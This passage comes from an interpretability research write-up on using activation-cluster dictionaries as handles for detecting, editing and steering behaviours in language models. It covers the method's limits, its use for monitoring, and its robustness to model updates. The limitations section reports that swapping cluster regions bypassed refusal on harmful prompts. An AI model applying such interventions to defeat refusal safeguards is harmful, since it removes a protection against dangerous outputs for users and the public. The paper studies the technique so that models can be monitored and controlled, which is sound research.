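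Rumbelow also compared a classifier using one region of the coarsest dictionary with one using a single coordinate of the activation. The region classifier reached 98% of the coordinate classifier's accuracy, but both were only about 65% accurate, so the single coordinate is a weak standard. The gap widened with five of each, to 70.8% accuracy for regions and 78.0% for coordinates.

Cluster handles work less well for editing than for prediction. Rumbelow rebuilt each activation from its nearest region in the coarsest dictionary and one number for how far it extended in the region's direction. This accounted for only about half of the variance. On the RAVEL questions about cities and other entities, the score for changing the intended fact was 0.05 to 0.06 out of 1. The finer dictionaries might do better, but a region that detects a topic well can evidently still be too crude for editing a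 fact.

Keeping the distances to all exemplars could reduce the loss, as could adding directions within each region, as mixtures of factor analyzers do. But both options lose some of the simplicity that made a single region number attractive.

### Small models and short tests

The evidence for clusters as handles on refusal comes mainly from two instruction-tuned models with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the Taboo models have 9 billion. Larger models might have clearer regions for behaviours, or they might combine more features in each activation and divide weak ones further. Even small models can differ substantially, as Gemma's regions are based on tokens and Llama's on topics.

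The texts are also short. Rumbelow built the general dictionaries from 128-token passages, so they contain no activations from later in a document or conversation, which a monitor would constantly have to handle. The refusal experiments used single requests, so they didn't test whether a region keeps its meaning after twenty turns. These dictionaries may therefore be least suitable for persona drift, which develops over many turns.

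Some of the most important results are based on few test items. The swap that bypassed refusal used 32 harmful prompts per layer, and one language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the replies. Each judgement changes the compliance rate by about three percentage points, so a few borderline replies could reorder the layers where compliance was 12% to 22%, but would not change the main result. A second judge or human ratings would help most with replies that give partial instructions along with warnings.

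The test prompts were not completely new either. They had contributed to the centre and the clusters, and their labels had helped decide which regions counted as harmful, although Rumbelow excluded them from the averages used in the swap and none of them had founded a region. This overlap is unlikely to produce such a large effect by itself, but it leaves open how well the swap would work on a new kind of harmful request.

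AxBench has more items, with 36 positive and 36 negative test passages for each of its 500 concepts. But its concepts come from automatic descriptions of features that an SAE has already found, so a good score does not show that clusters can find behaviours that SAEs miss. The score also depends on details of the method. With 5,796 regions, Rumbelow's clusters scored 0.937 using region means but 0.832 using exemplars. A finer dictionary of 18,674 regions scored 0.930, slightly below the best result.

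#### When the model changes

Developers update models often, and any change to the weights can move the activations. Even quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, may affect a handle. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines this for a steering method that clusters activations with and without a property, such as toxicity, and pairs the clusters to decide how to steer each activation. If a method uses a single difference between average activations, a weight change can alter only the direction or length of that difference. A clustered method can fail in more ways, because the change can also alter how clusters are paired or which cluster an activation is assigned to.

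After a model update, rebuilding the clusters takes less effort than the steps that follow. Rumbelow's dictionary of 5,796 regions took only 221 batches of text to build. But a developer would also have to label the regions, choose a layer for any intervention and set new alarm thresholds, all of which need labelled prompts and tests of the model's behaviour.

Exemplars could make relabelling easier because each one comes with the prompt that produced it. A developer could run the old prompts through the updated model and see which new regions they fall in. Rumbelow used this approach to compare Gemma with Llama. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 44% of the tuned Gemma's harmful regions mapped to a Llama region and back again. Two versions of the same model might match better, especially at the same layer. But a small update could change how the model behaves even on prompts that stay in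 their old regions, so the developer would still need to check the replies before relying on the old labels.
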